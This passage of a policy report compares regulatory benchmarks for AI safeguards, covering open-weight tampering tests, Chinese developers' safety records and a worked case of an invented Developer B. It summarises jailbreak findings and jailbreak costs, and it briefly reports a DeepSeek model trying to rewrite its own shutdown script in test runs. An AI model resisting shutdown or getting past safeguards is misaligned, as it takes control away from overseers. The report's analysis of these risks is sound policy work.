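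The altered gpt-oss model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, and by a single point. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in biology or cybersecurity either.

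This is much better evidence than a refusal rate because it measures what an attacker could end up with. But it covers only the attacks OpenAI tried, using tools available in 2025, and the company had an interest in a result that let it release the model.

### Staged release and withholding

A developer can also release its model in stages. Mistral offered Large 4 through its own service on October 6, 2026, while security companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested a version with fewer restrictions. It published the weights on October 29, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Z.ai similarly gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered a hosted version, and then published the weights.

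Mistral trained the model for three more weeks after the preview, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 28% to 41%. Unless the outside testers also received the later versions, they examined a weaker model than the public got. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after any material change in training. This is especially important when a release can't be reversed.

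Staged release also stops helping once the last stage is over. GLM-5.3 had a staged release, but in October Epoch AI reported using it to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks.

A developer could in principle keep part of the model on its own servers or publish it in a form that runs only on approved chips, but neither method is ready for ordinary use at this scale. A third method, running the model encrypted, is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, while Mistral Large 4 has a trillion.

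### The case for open weights

Open weights have large enough benefits that a regulator should not treat openness as mere carelessness. Researchers need the weights for much of the work on how models function internally, and outsiders can use them to check a developer's claims without its permission. Small companies can build on a capable model without paying to train one. Hospitals and other organisations with sensitive data can run the model on their own premises, and speakers of less common languages can adapt it to their needs.

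Open models also help defenders. In one test Mistral cites, a model must reproduce a real software vulnerability and then repair it. Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. Those refusals may stop some attackers, but they leave a security team without help when it needs to prove that a flaw is real.

Independence from suppliers may be the strongest argument for open weights, because nobody else can switch off a model that a company runs on its own computers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. The worry is reasonable, since a government order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for every customer in June.

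Vetted access to a closed model could provide much of the research and defence benefit of open weights, but not the independence they offer. But many users could get most of these benefits from an open model somewhat behind the frontier, so withholding the few most dangerous models would sacrifice much less than ending open release altogether.

### Four possible benchmarks

A regulator could hold an open-weight developer to any of these:

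- **The same measures** that closed developers use.
- **The same residual risk**, meaning the danger that remains after a closed developer's safeguards have done their work.
- **The practice of the best open-weight developer.**
- **The added risk** over models that are already public.

If open-weight developers had to adopt the same measures as closed developers, they could comply by publishing a classifier next to the weights, but an attacker would not use it. If the law required a classifier that users couldn't remove, no open-weight model could comply, including models too weak to hurt anybody. Identical requirements still look fair to closed developers, who pay for classifiers and lose customers to false refusals.

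Requiring the same residual risk is more principled than requiring the same safeguards, because the public cares about the danger and not about which software reduces it. But this test would severely restrict open models. Suppose that developer A's closed model, without safeguards, would raise an attacker's chance of success by 5 percentage points, and that A's safeguards stop 98% of attackers, so the average attacker gains 0.1 points. If every attacker can strip the safeguards from developer B's open model, that model must raise the chance of success by no more than 0.1 points. If half of them lack the skill or money to do so, the limit is 0.2. The test therefore allows A's underlying model to be 25 to 50 times as helpful to an attacker as B's.

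Above that limit, no amount of spending on safeguards would make B's release acceptable, so the benchmark effectively bans B from publishing the weights. The limit also depends on A's safeguards. If A improves them to stop 99.8% of attackers, the limit for B falls by a factor of ten, even though B's model is no more dangerous than before. A regulator could avoid this by setting a fixed level of acceptable risk for each capability threshold instead of tying it to A's latest classifier.

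Such a ban is less extreme than it sounds. Tse and colleagues propose suspending release when a model crosses certain "red lines", even though Z.ai publishes its own models' weights. They also want lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones. B could still sell its model through a hosted service with safeguards or give the weights to approved users, although a leak from any of them would have the same effect as publication.

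Matching the best open-weight developer is feasible by definition and would raise standards a good deal. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Six mentioned filtering data for safety, one (OpenAI's gpt-oss) reported tampering tests, and none mentioned staged release or tamper-resistant training. Some developers may do more than they report, but a median benchmark based on these documents would require little more than a few sentences about data filtering. Mistral and Z.ai have since staged releases, so a rule based on what two peers do could now require staged release. OpenAI's tampering tests would count as a single leader's practice, and other developers would have to either adopt them or explain why they had not.

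The objection to this benchmark is that even the best open-weight developer may be too dangerous. In the 1989 chemicals case, the Fifth Circuit rejected a separate category for plants that had chosen weaker treatment ponds, and publishing weights is also a choice. The comparison is imperfect because the ponds had no public benefits like those of open models, but it is still a good reason to combine the benchmark with a limit on risk.

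The added-risk benchmark is the most lenient. If an equally capable model is already public, blocking another gives up the benefits of openness for almost no gain in safety. OpenAI used this argument to support releasing gpt-oss, because an existing open model scored about as well on most biology tests. The comparison was cautious in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not its competitors, which made the competitors look less dangerous than they could be.

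Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk compound. If each new model is allowed to add 5% to the risk, ten releases raise it by 63%. A regulator should therefore measure added risk from a fixed date, and never accept a small increase as an excuse for crossing the limit on the worst harms.

That suggests combining three of the four. Every capable open-weight developer would filter biology data, test a tampered version of its model and stage the release. It could publish the weights only if the residual risk were below a fixed limit. Below that limit, a developer whose model adds almost no risk could get lighter testing.

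### Mistral Large 4, Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Amazon (2026) published scores for all three models when it released Ergo on December 1. The table compares them with three closed models on software tasks (DeepSWE) and scientific computing tasks (Terminal-Bench Science).

| Model | Weights | Software | Scientific computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Open | 77.9% | 35.7% |
| Ergo (Amazon) | Open | 74.2% | 21.3% |
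| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 59.1% | 3.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 71.2% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 69.2% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Closed | 60.1% | 9.0% |

None of the three open models could meet a strict requirement to use the same measures as closed developers. The comparison with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on residual risk is also troubling. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either closed model, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo scored higher than both on both tests. Neither test measures help with a weapon, so the scores don't prove that the open models are too dangerous to publish. But they are reason to put the burden of proof on the developers, who should have to test tampered versions of these models.

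In its safety framework, Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a critical threshold, such as the ability to guide someone in developing biological weapons. For an open-weight model, almost the only appropriate safeguard at that point would be to keep the weights private. Amazon's decision to publish Ergo therefore makes sense only if Ergo stays below the threshold even after harmful fine-tuning, and a regulator should ask for evidence that it does.

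Amazon has a better argument on added risk. Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on eight of the twelve benchmarks in Amazon's comparison, and three of the four that Ergo wins are Amazon's own. KIberblick reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro also leads on Artificial Analysis' general index, with 47 points to Ergo's 38. But none of these results cover biology, where Ergo could still be ahead.

Mistral's main risk is in cybersecurity. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, compared with 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These refusals are useful protection against casual misuse of the released version, but the refusal rate is a poor measure of residual risk because fine-tuning can remove the refusals. Whether Large 4 adds risk beyond that of other open models depends on the test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open model, scores 57% on Artificial Analysis'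 cyber index, against 51% for Large 4. But Large 4 scored 82% at reproducing and repairing vulnerabilities, the highest of any model, and being able to reproduce vulnerabilities is also useful to an attacker.

Of the three, Kimi K3.1 Pro is the hardest to defend on the grounds that its release adds little risk. It has the best open-weight score on eight of Amazon's twelve benchmarks, so Moonshot can't easily point to a stronger model that was already public. Under the combined rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need the most thorough tampering tests before release.

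## Which benchmark should apply to Chinese developers

Chinese developers should probably meet the same capability-based floor as developers anywhere else, including the same limit on publishing weights. China's binding rules do not clearly require this, because they deal mainly with content. Foreign governments can do little beyond setting conditions for companies that use or host Chinese models. Chinese developers also differ too much from each other to be judged as a group.

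### What Chinese developers already have to do

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, but not services offered only abroad. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion has to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. Recent enforcement fits that description. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, penalised the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking labelling rules. A model could therefore satisfy the regulator on content and still help someone plan a cyberattack.

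Catastrophic misuse appears mostly in documents that bind nobody:

- **AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0** (September 2025) comes from two bodies under the internet regulator, with contributions from Alibaba and Huawei. It warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and tells developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of training data.
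- **The AI Industry Alliance's safety commitments** (December 2024) have 17 original signatories, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The companies promised to set up safety teams and attack their own models before release, but the commitments set no level of protection.
- **The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework**, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is the closest to a Western safety framework because it defines "red lines" for severe risks. Companies can choose whether to use it.

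The government's framework is weakest on open weights. It warns that open models will make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but the only remedy it proposes is to assess further how flaws spread from one model to another. Mills reports that version 3.0 came out in September 2026 and extends to open-source models and AI agents. Mills describes its controls as mandatory, but version 2.0 was only guidance, so a foreign regulator should confirm this before relying on it. But Chinese guidance can become binding quickly. Officials drafted a plan for technical standards within four months of the framework's first version, and some of the labelling standards are already in force.

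China may soon have a broader law. On November 3, 2026, its main planning agency said it was speeding up AI legislation, according to *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (凤凰网 [Phoenix news site], 2026). Safety standards would cover a model's whole life cycle, and developers would have to manage risks more actively and disclose incidents and vulnerabilities. Transition periods and regulatory sandboxes would ease the burden on companies. The agency also said it would keep encouraging open development, so the law may not restrict open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

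### DeepSeek's new policy

DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on December 3, 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists the policy's four main areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are nearly the same as the four systemic risks in the EU Code of Practice, which DeepSeek has not signed. The company may be preparing for European enforcement, or it may agree with the list. Either way, its policy makes it hard for a Chinese developer to argue that these risks are a purely Western concern.

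The policy requires separate approvals for a hosted service and for publishing weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This is a real improvement. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of test runs without the provider's guardrails, compared with 12% with them. (Concordia works with Z.ai, a competitor of DeepSeek, so it isn't entirely disinterested.)

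DeepSeek will compare a model with the strongest open model available and the leading closed ones before publishing its weights. The comparison with open models is a form of the added-risk test and has the same weaknesses. The comparison with closed models could be worse if it ignores their safeguards. A regulator should ask DeepSeek to compare its model without safeguards to what an attacker can get from a competitor's model with its safeguards in place.

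### What government testers found

The best public evidence on Chinese safeguards comes from the American and British governments, neither of which is neutral about Chinese AI. CAISI, the American testing centre, belongs to the Commerce Department, which has also put Z.ai on its list of companies subject to export restrictions. But both governments publish a good deal about their methods, and some of their findings favour the Chinese companies.

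CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed of these tests. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks, but it complied with all ten requests to build a working exploit for a known software flaw. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but fewer than the other Chinese models. It also seemed more resistant than other Chinese open models to jailbreaks and to hijacking through planted instructions.

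CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai might use on its hosted service, while the American models had their classifiers switched on. This is an unfair comparison of the companies' hosted products, but the right one for assessing what an attacker could do, since an attacker can download GLM-5.2 but not Claude.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a similar weakness in Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking a simulated company network. The two institutes first published their results on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so the weakness did not come from users tampering with a downloaded copy.

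Yet Kimi K3 refused 94% of malicious cyber requests in Mistral's published figures. The results probably differ because refusal tests use openly malicious requests, while an exploit-building task looks much like ordinary security work. A benchmark based on refusal rates would overstate the strength of the safeguards on both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

Kimi K3 was also much less capable than the leading American models. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It never gained full control of the target program in 41 exploit tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20. A capability-based rule would therefore have required less of Moonshot in July than of Anthropic or OpenAI, but it would still have required some safeguards.

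DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's cyber tasks, but a few retries got past the refusals. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. The gap was six to ten months for the open models the institute tested through most of 2025. CAISI found DeepSeek about eight months behind on a broader measure, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

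### What competitors and academics found

Z.ai took more care with its next model, GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Z.ai said these included a system to screen risky requests, another to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks (Baptista and Chen, Reuters). It also published two cyber capability scores (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*), after reporting none for GLM-5.2.

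Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards on Z.ai's model between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and designed the test, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The Claude result is easier to believe because FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's flagship model.

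The security firm Irregular, which has worked for American developers, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). The cyberattack result was Irregular's strongest for an open model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading closed models.

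The most useful comparison for Alibaba is a Chinese one. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 against three American models in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, a study led by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai. The table shows their scores on text, where higher is safer.

| Model | Standard safety tests | Under attack | 18 languages | Regulatory compliance |
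|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 91.6% | 54.3% | 77.5% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88.1% | 41.2% | 67.0% | 73.5% |
| Doubao 1.8 (ByteDance) | 82.1% | 31.4% | 51.8% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-VL (Alibaba) | 80.2% | 33.4% | 64.0% | 77.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 66.6% | 46.4% | 46.0% | 46.0% |

The two Chinese models did worst under attack, but both beat Grok on the other three measures. Qwen3-VL also beat Gemini on compliance and ranked second to GPT-5.2 on attacks that combined text with images. Ma and colleagues describe Qwen as good at following explicit rules and poor at recognising disguised harm, roughly as one would expect from a company whose regulator concentrates on forbidden content.

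A Chinese-led team had no obvious reason to favour an American model, so GPT-5.2's first place is fairly credible. The report's commentary is less reliable, because it places Grok last or nearly last on every measure although Grok had the second-highest score under attack. All five models are also old now.

Among the four main Chinese developers, Z.ai has the best record on process, with a staged release and a risk framework co-written with Concordia, but its safeguards failed Anthropic's test. DeepSeek now has a more specific policy than most but no record yet of following it. Moonshot has the most capable open model and the least public evidence of careful release. Alibaba did moderately well in an old test and publishes a free classifier, but it had no published safety framework as of June. The Future of Life Institute graded xAI and Mistral lower than Alibaba and Z.ai, so nationality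 is a poor guide to which developers are lagging.

### A cost that competitors escape

American developers' main objection to strict safeguards is that Chinese competitors don't pay for them. Judging by prices, the cost of computing does not seem to be the main problem. The British institute estimated that one long cyber test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the $85 included a 20% overhead for safeguards, as high as that of OpenAI's new monitoring, the price without it would be about $71, still more than one and a half times GLM-5.2's and about 60 times DeepSeek's.

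Losing customers is a more serious problem. If Claude refuses to reproduce a software flaw, a security team can download GLM-5.3 and do the work with that. Access programmes for vetted users reduce this loss, though small teams may find it easier to download a model than to apply.

American revenue thresholds make the inequality worse. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, well below the $500 million threshold in SB 53 and RAISE. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and at that rate it would not cross the threshold until 2028, although investors valued it at $65 billion in July 2026. A threshold based on spending would help if the regulator could get reliable figures from a foreign company.

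Protecting an American model can give defenders valuable time, even if, as a stronger version of the objection holds, it achieves nothing once an unprotected Chinese model can do the same. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders in April 2026, and GLM-5.3 became comparably good at building exploits about five months later. By Anthropic's count, the defenders used this head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The count comes from the company that designed the programme and covers flaws found rather than fixed, but even a fraction of that number would be a considerable benefit.

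Once a downloadable model is equally capable in a particular ability, a regulator could relax the safeguard duty for that ability and keep it for anything no downloadable model can do. Lowering the whole standard to match the Chinese developers would leave the world's most capable models poorly protected.

### Whose level should apply

Holding Chinese developers to the global leader's level would, in theory, protect the public best. But the leaders are American companies, and this benchmark would effectively ban the business model of Chinese companies that publish their weights. Z.ai argues that advanced cyber defence tools should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams, not controlled by a few closed-model companies. DeepSeek says open weights speed up research and let outsiders inspect a model's behaviour.

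These objections would be hard to dismiss if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote the standard through their planned standards body, with no Chinese member and no regulator above them. They are weaker as arguments against safeguards, because Z.ai thought GLM-5.3 dangerous enough to delay. The disagreement is therefore partly about who sets the standard.

A median of Chinese developers would be easier for Beijing to accept and would cost the developers little, but it would be a poor standard. Z.ai is the median of the three Chinese developers by refusal rate in Mistral's comparison. Its GLM-5.3 scored 87%, which looks respectable, yet Anthropic got past the model's safeguards at least 64% of the time. People outside China would also have no say in this benchmark, even though anyone can download the models and use them against targets abroad. American developers would have good reason to complain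 about it.

A common floor tied to capability has the best claim to legitimacy, because the same test would apply to Amazon, Mistral and xAI. Chinese documents already include much of its content. Framework 2.0 recommends filtering weapons data, and DeepSeek accepts that publishing weights needs separate approval. The floor would require every developer to test a tampered copy of its model and keep the weights private above a fixed level of risk. If everyone complied, these steps would not put any developer at a competitive disadvantage.

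Enforcement is the weak point because only the Chinese government can reliably stop a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous model, perhaps by extending its registration system to model weights or by using the planned law. The EU can fine a company that offers its model there, but it may struggle to collect the fine if the company has few European assets. China and the United States agreed in September to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue would be a sensible place to compare tests for biological and cyber misuse, even if the two governments agree on nothing else.

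### Conditions on use and procurement abroad

Foreign governments have the most control over the companies that use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Their November report compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove after small carriers had bought it for years. It also warns that anyone can strip an open model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees' chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

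The companies' answers show why an ordinary sales rule would miss most of this use. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has a contract with a Chinese developer or has paid one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A rule would therefore have to apply to the American company that runs the model. It should also cover products built on a Chinese model under another name.

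A government can legitimately decide what it buys and can check its contractors. But the two Republican chairmen are concerned largely with dependence on China, which is a different problem from weak safeguards. Their proposal would exclude a Qwen model with strong safeguards but allow an equally capable American model with none. It could also burden companies that want federal work, since DoorDash estimates that replacing one embedded model would take six months.

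Conditions based on tests would do more for safety. They could require the host to run a classifier, restrict risky uses and show that the original developer had tested a tampered version of the model before release. American and European models would face the same conditions. Procurement officials could build on CAISI's existing agreement to support evaluations when the federal government buys AI for its USAi platform (NIST).

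These conditions would put limited pressure on Chinese developers as long as their American users pay them nothing. The committees found that newer licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so the pressure may grow. The conditions would still not affect criminals. The House report describes break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. No American purchasing rule would have prevented those break-ins, but a decision in China to withhold the model's weights might have.

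## A worked assessment of one lagging developer

Suppose that in December 2026 a regulator has to decide whether Developer B may keep selling its flagship model to the public. B and its figures are invented, but its competitors' test results are real. B has revenue of $600 million a year and a closed model about as capable as the leaders' models were nine months earlier, in March. It protects the model with refusal training and a filter that screens users' requests but not the model's answers. A tester using FAR.AI's methods needs about $200 to find a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons, but finds none for biological weapons. B's weight security is about SL2.

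B fails on chemical weapons under every benchmark, passes provisionally on biological weapons, and probably has no extra duty on theft yet. The benchmarks differ mostly in how much work they would require of B.

### Purpose, peers and threats

The regulator is setting a condition of sale, so B needs a requirement that it can identify in advance and meet. A buyer with the same evidence could just choose another supplier. Existing law doesn't settle the matter. B used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, so California's SB 53 applies, but that law holds B only to its own safety framework, in which B commits to nothing beyond the safeguards it already has. The EU Code of Practice probably covers B too, but it lets B write its own criteria for acceptable risk.

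The regulator then publishes a rule for choosing peers before it looks at any scores. In this example, a peer is any developer that sells the public a closed model past the capability level at which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added stronger biology safeguards in 2025. FAR.AI has published comparable results for four companies that meet this rule. All four have since released newer models, so a real regulator would repeat the test on the newer models and add any other developer that qualifies.

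The regulator judges chemical misuse, biological misuse and theft separately. It also tests every version of the product, because a developer may offer one model with different safeguards on different platforms, as *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out. If a cloud company resells B's model without the input filter, the regulator should judge B by that version.

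### What the peers have shown

The competitors' figures are estimates by Timm and colleagues of what an attacker would pay to find one universal jailbreak.

| Developer | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Fable 5) | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | $307 | Above $14,200 |
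| B (invented) | $200 | Above $14,200 |
| xAI (Grok 4.5) | $102 | Above $14,200 |

B's $200 is comparable with these figures only if the tester used the same settings. For Grok 4.5, the median cost across the five domains is $164 if the attacker first tries each attack on eight requests. It rises to $323 with 30 requests, and to $925 if the attacker skips this check. A developer could therefore make its safeguards look several times stronger than Grok 4.5's just by choosing a different procedure.

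No outside party has published a check of any peer's model-weight security. The regulator records Anthropic's claims and Google DeepMind's targets as such and does not turn them into requirements.

### The verdict under each rule

| Rule | Requirement for chemical weapons | B at $200 | What would turn this into a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Above $14,200 | Fails | Withstanding every attack in the test |
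| Average of the best three | Above $9,500 | Fails | In practice, withstanding every attack |
| Median of the four peers | Above $7,250 | Fails | Adding three developers weaker than B to the peer set |
| What at least two peers do | Above $14,200 | Fails | Withstanding every attack in the test |
| What at least three peers do | $307 | Fails | Making B's jailbreak $107 more expensive |

The rules in the last two rows would require very different amounts of work from B. Under the two-peer rule, B needs a much stronger defence, probably including a classifier that reads the model's answers. Under the three-peer rule, it could comply by patching a few known attacks. B would then still be in the lowest band used by Timm and colleagues, who class any safeguard that costs less than $500 to break as weak. A three-peer rule can be demanding in an industry of nine, but here three is most of the peer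 set, so the regulator should use the two-peer rule.

The median depends heavily on which of these four companies the regulator includes. Leaving out either Anthropic or OpenAI lowers it to $307, while leaving out either Google DeepMind or xAI raises it above $14,200. B fails in either case because its jailbreak costs $200. If the jailbreak cost $400, the verdict would depend on which company the regulator left out.

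It also makes more sense for the regulator to require B to withstand the same set of attacks, updated to include current ones, than to write "$14,200" into a rule. That number is a lower bound, and a tester with twice the budget would have reported a higher one for the same models.

B passes under every rule for biological weapons, but only provisionally, because FAR.AI's automated graders were least reliable in biology. The regulator should have people read a sample of B's answers. If B's $200 jailbreak had been for biological weapons, B would have been behind its weakest peer and failed under every rule.

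The peer rules produce no requirement for theft, so the regulator turns to the fixed attacker in the EU Code, which implies about SL3. B falls short of SL3, but the Code exempts models less capable than one whose weights are already public. Open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's general index, and B is nine months behind, so B is probably exempt for now. It will need SL3 before it releases a model that beats the best open-weight model, so it should start preparing early.

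### Capability, availability and cost

B's model is past the 2025 threshold, so the chemical requirement applies. The leaders' slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, are probably closer to B's in ability, and they also withstood every attack.

B's best defence is that attackers can already download a more capable model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that even the best-scoring open-weight model refused less than half of the test prompts on dangerous biology. Because closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones, SecureBio concludes that safeguards on closed models add little practical security while capable, permissive open models are freely available. On these figures, B's model is about five months behind the best open models, so strengthening its safeguards might not protect anyone.

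This is the weakest point in the case against B. But B has offered only general benchmark scores, which may understate its model's skill at chemistry. The regulator should keep the duty in place until B shows by testing that a downloadable model gives at least as much help with chemical weapons as its own, and should then relax it.

The availability of safeguards is less of a problem for the regulator's case. Anthropic has published how to build a classifier for chemical weapons, and B controls its own model, so it can also build the internal probe, which takes little compute. Downloading a finished classifier would probably not be enough. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* bases its conclusion on tests of open classifiers against unfamiliar biology threats. LatchBio had also found that services from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse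 routine scientific questions more often than test questions with a hidden biosecurity risk. B should therefore match its peers' resistance to attack without copying their refusals of routine questions, and the regulator should measure both.

Suppose B hires 15 people for the classifier at $400,000 each and spends $2 million a year on testing. Under the earlier assumptions, computing and lost sales add $2.4 million each. The total cost is $12.8 million a year, or 2.1% of revenue. If the classifier added 20% to computing costs instead of 1%, the total would be about $58 million, or nearly 10% of revenue, and B would have a reasonable case for more time to find a cheaper design.

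The British test gives a rough check on whether $12.8 million is too much. If *k* is 10, the cost is not grossly disproportionate as long as the classifier prevents at least $1.28 million of expected harm a year. For a disaster that would cost $10 billion, the classifier would have to cut the yearly chance by about 1 in 7,800, or by about 1 in 780 if *k* is barely above one. Nobody can measure chances this small, but B would find it hard to argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate.

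### Proof of equivalent protection

B may propose a different mix of safeguards, such as a better input filter combined with close monitoring of accounts. The regulator asks that B's whole system withstand the same attacks as the two leaders' systems, without refusing many more harmless questions. This is easier to check than whether B has conclusively ruled out the risk, which is the condition for less advanced measures in the EU Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025).

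A test with too few attacks can miss universal jailbreaks. About 1.8% of FAR.AI's random attacks were universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a test of only 100 random attacks would find none about 16% of the time. With 1,000 attacks, the chance of finding none is practically zero. The tester should therefore use as many attacks on B as were used on its peers, and should also switch off one layer at a time, much as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

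The regulator should choose the tester and guarantee its right to publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave ten of twelve companies 10% or less on letting outsiders repeat their safeguard tests. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.

### Deadline and review

A developer starting from nothing would get six months to deploy a first version and a year to withstand the attacks. B can move faster, and its model probably passed the 2025 threshold around February 2026, so it has had good reason to prepare. The regulator therefore halves both periods. B must have a working classifier by early March 2027 and pass the test by early June, even if it releases a new model before then.

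Until B passes, it limits detailed help with hazardous chemistry to vetted customers. B can model these limits on SecureBio's biology test, which sorts topics into those that developers should restrict, those for verified researchers and those open to everyone.

The regulator tests B again with each new model and at least every six months. Microsoft already promises to re-evaluate its models' capabilities at least that often, according to Stelling and colleagues, and SecureBio has found that refusals can change after release without any new model. Someone may also find a jailbreak between tests. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an industry proposal to rate jailbreaks partly by their scope and how easy they are to deploy. These ratings would help the regulator decide whether a new jailbreak is serious enough to reopen the decision.

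### Changing one fact at a time

If B published the model's weights, the combined rule for open-weight developers would apply instead of the $200 figure. B could publish only if a tampered copy stayed below the fixed limit on risk. The model might well pass, since better open models already exist. B could then give the model away but not sell it without a classifier, which seems odd. The regulator can avoid this by applying the same limit to both versions, so that the closed version doesn't need a classifier if a tampered copy is safe enough to publish.

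If B's revenue were $40 million, SB 53's main duties would no longer apply, but the model would be just as dangerous, so the chemical requirement would stay the same. Meeting it with ten classifier staff and $1 million for testing would cost about $5.3 million a year, or 13% of revenue. B should therefore get the full six and twelve months, access to a shared classifier service and subsidised tests, but it would still have to restrict hazardous chemistry in the meantime.

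Suppose one of the two leaders drops its output classifier to save compute, and a universal chemical jailbreak for its next model costs $400. The two-peer requirement falls from above $14,200 to $400, and the median falls from above $7,250 to about $354. The leading-developer benchmark stays the same because the other leader still withstands every attack. B fails under all three benchmarks, but it could now meet the two-peer requirement with a minor patch.

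This is a weakness of the two-peer rule in such a small industry. The regulator should keep the old requirement unless the company that withdrew the safeguard shows that the safeguard didn't work, that it cost far too much for the risk it removed, or that the company has a replacement at least as good. Two companies had already proved the safeguard was feasible, and one's later decision to save money doesn't change that. A leader's temporary absence from the market shouldn't lower the requirement either. A peer set limited to models on sale would have lost Claude Fable 5 during its suspension in June 2026, and the US government also restricted GPT-5.6, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*.

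### Signs of a badly set benchmark

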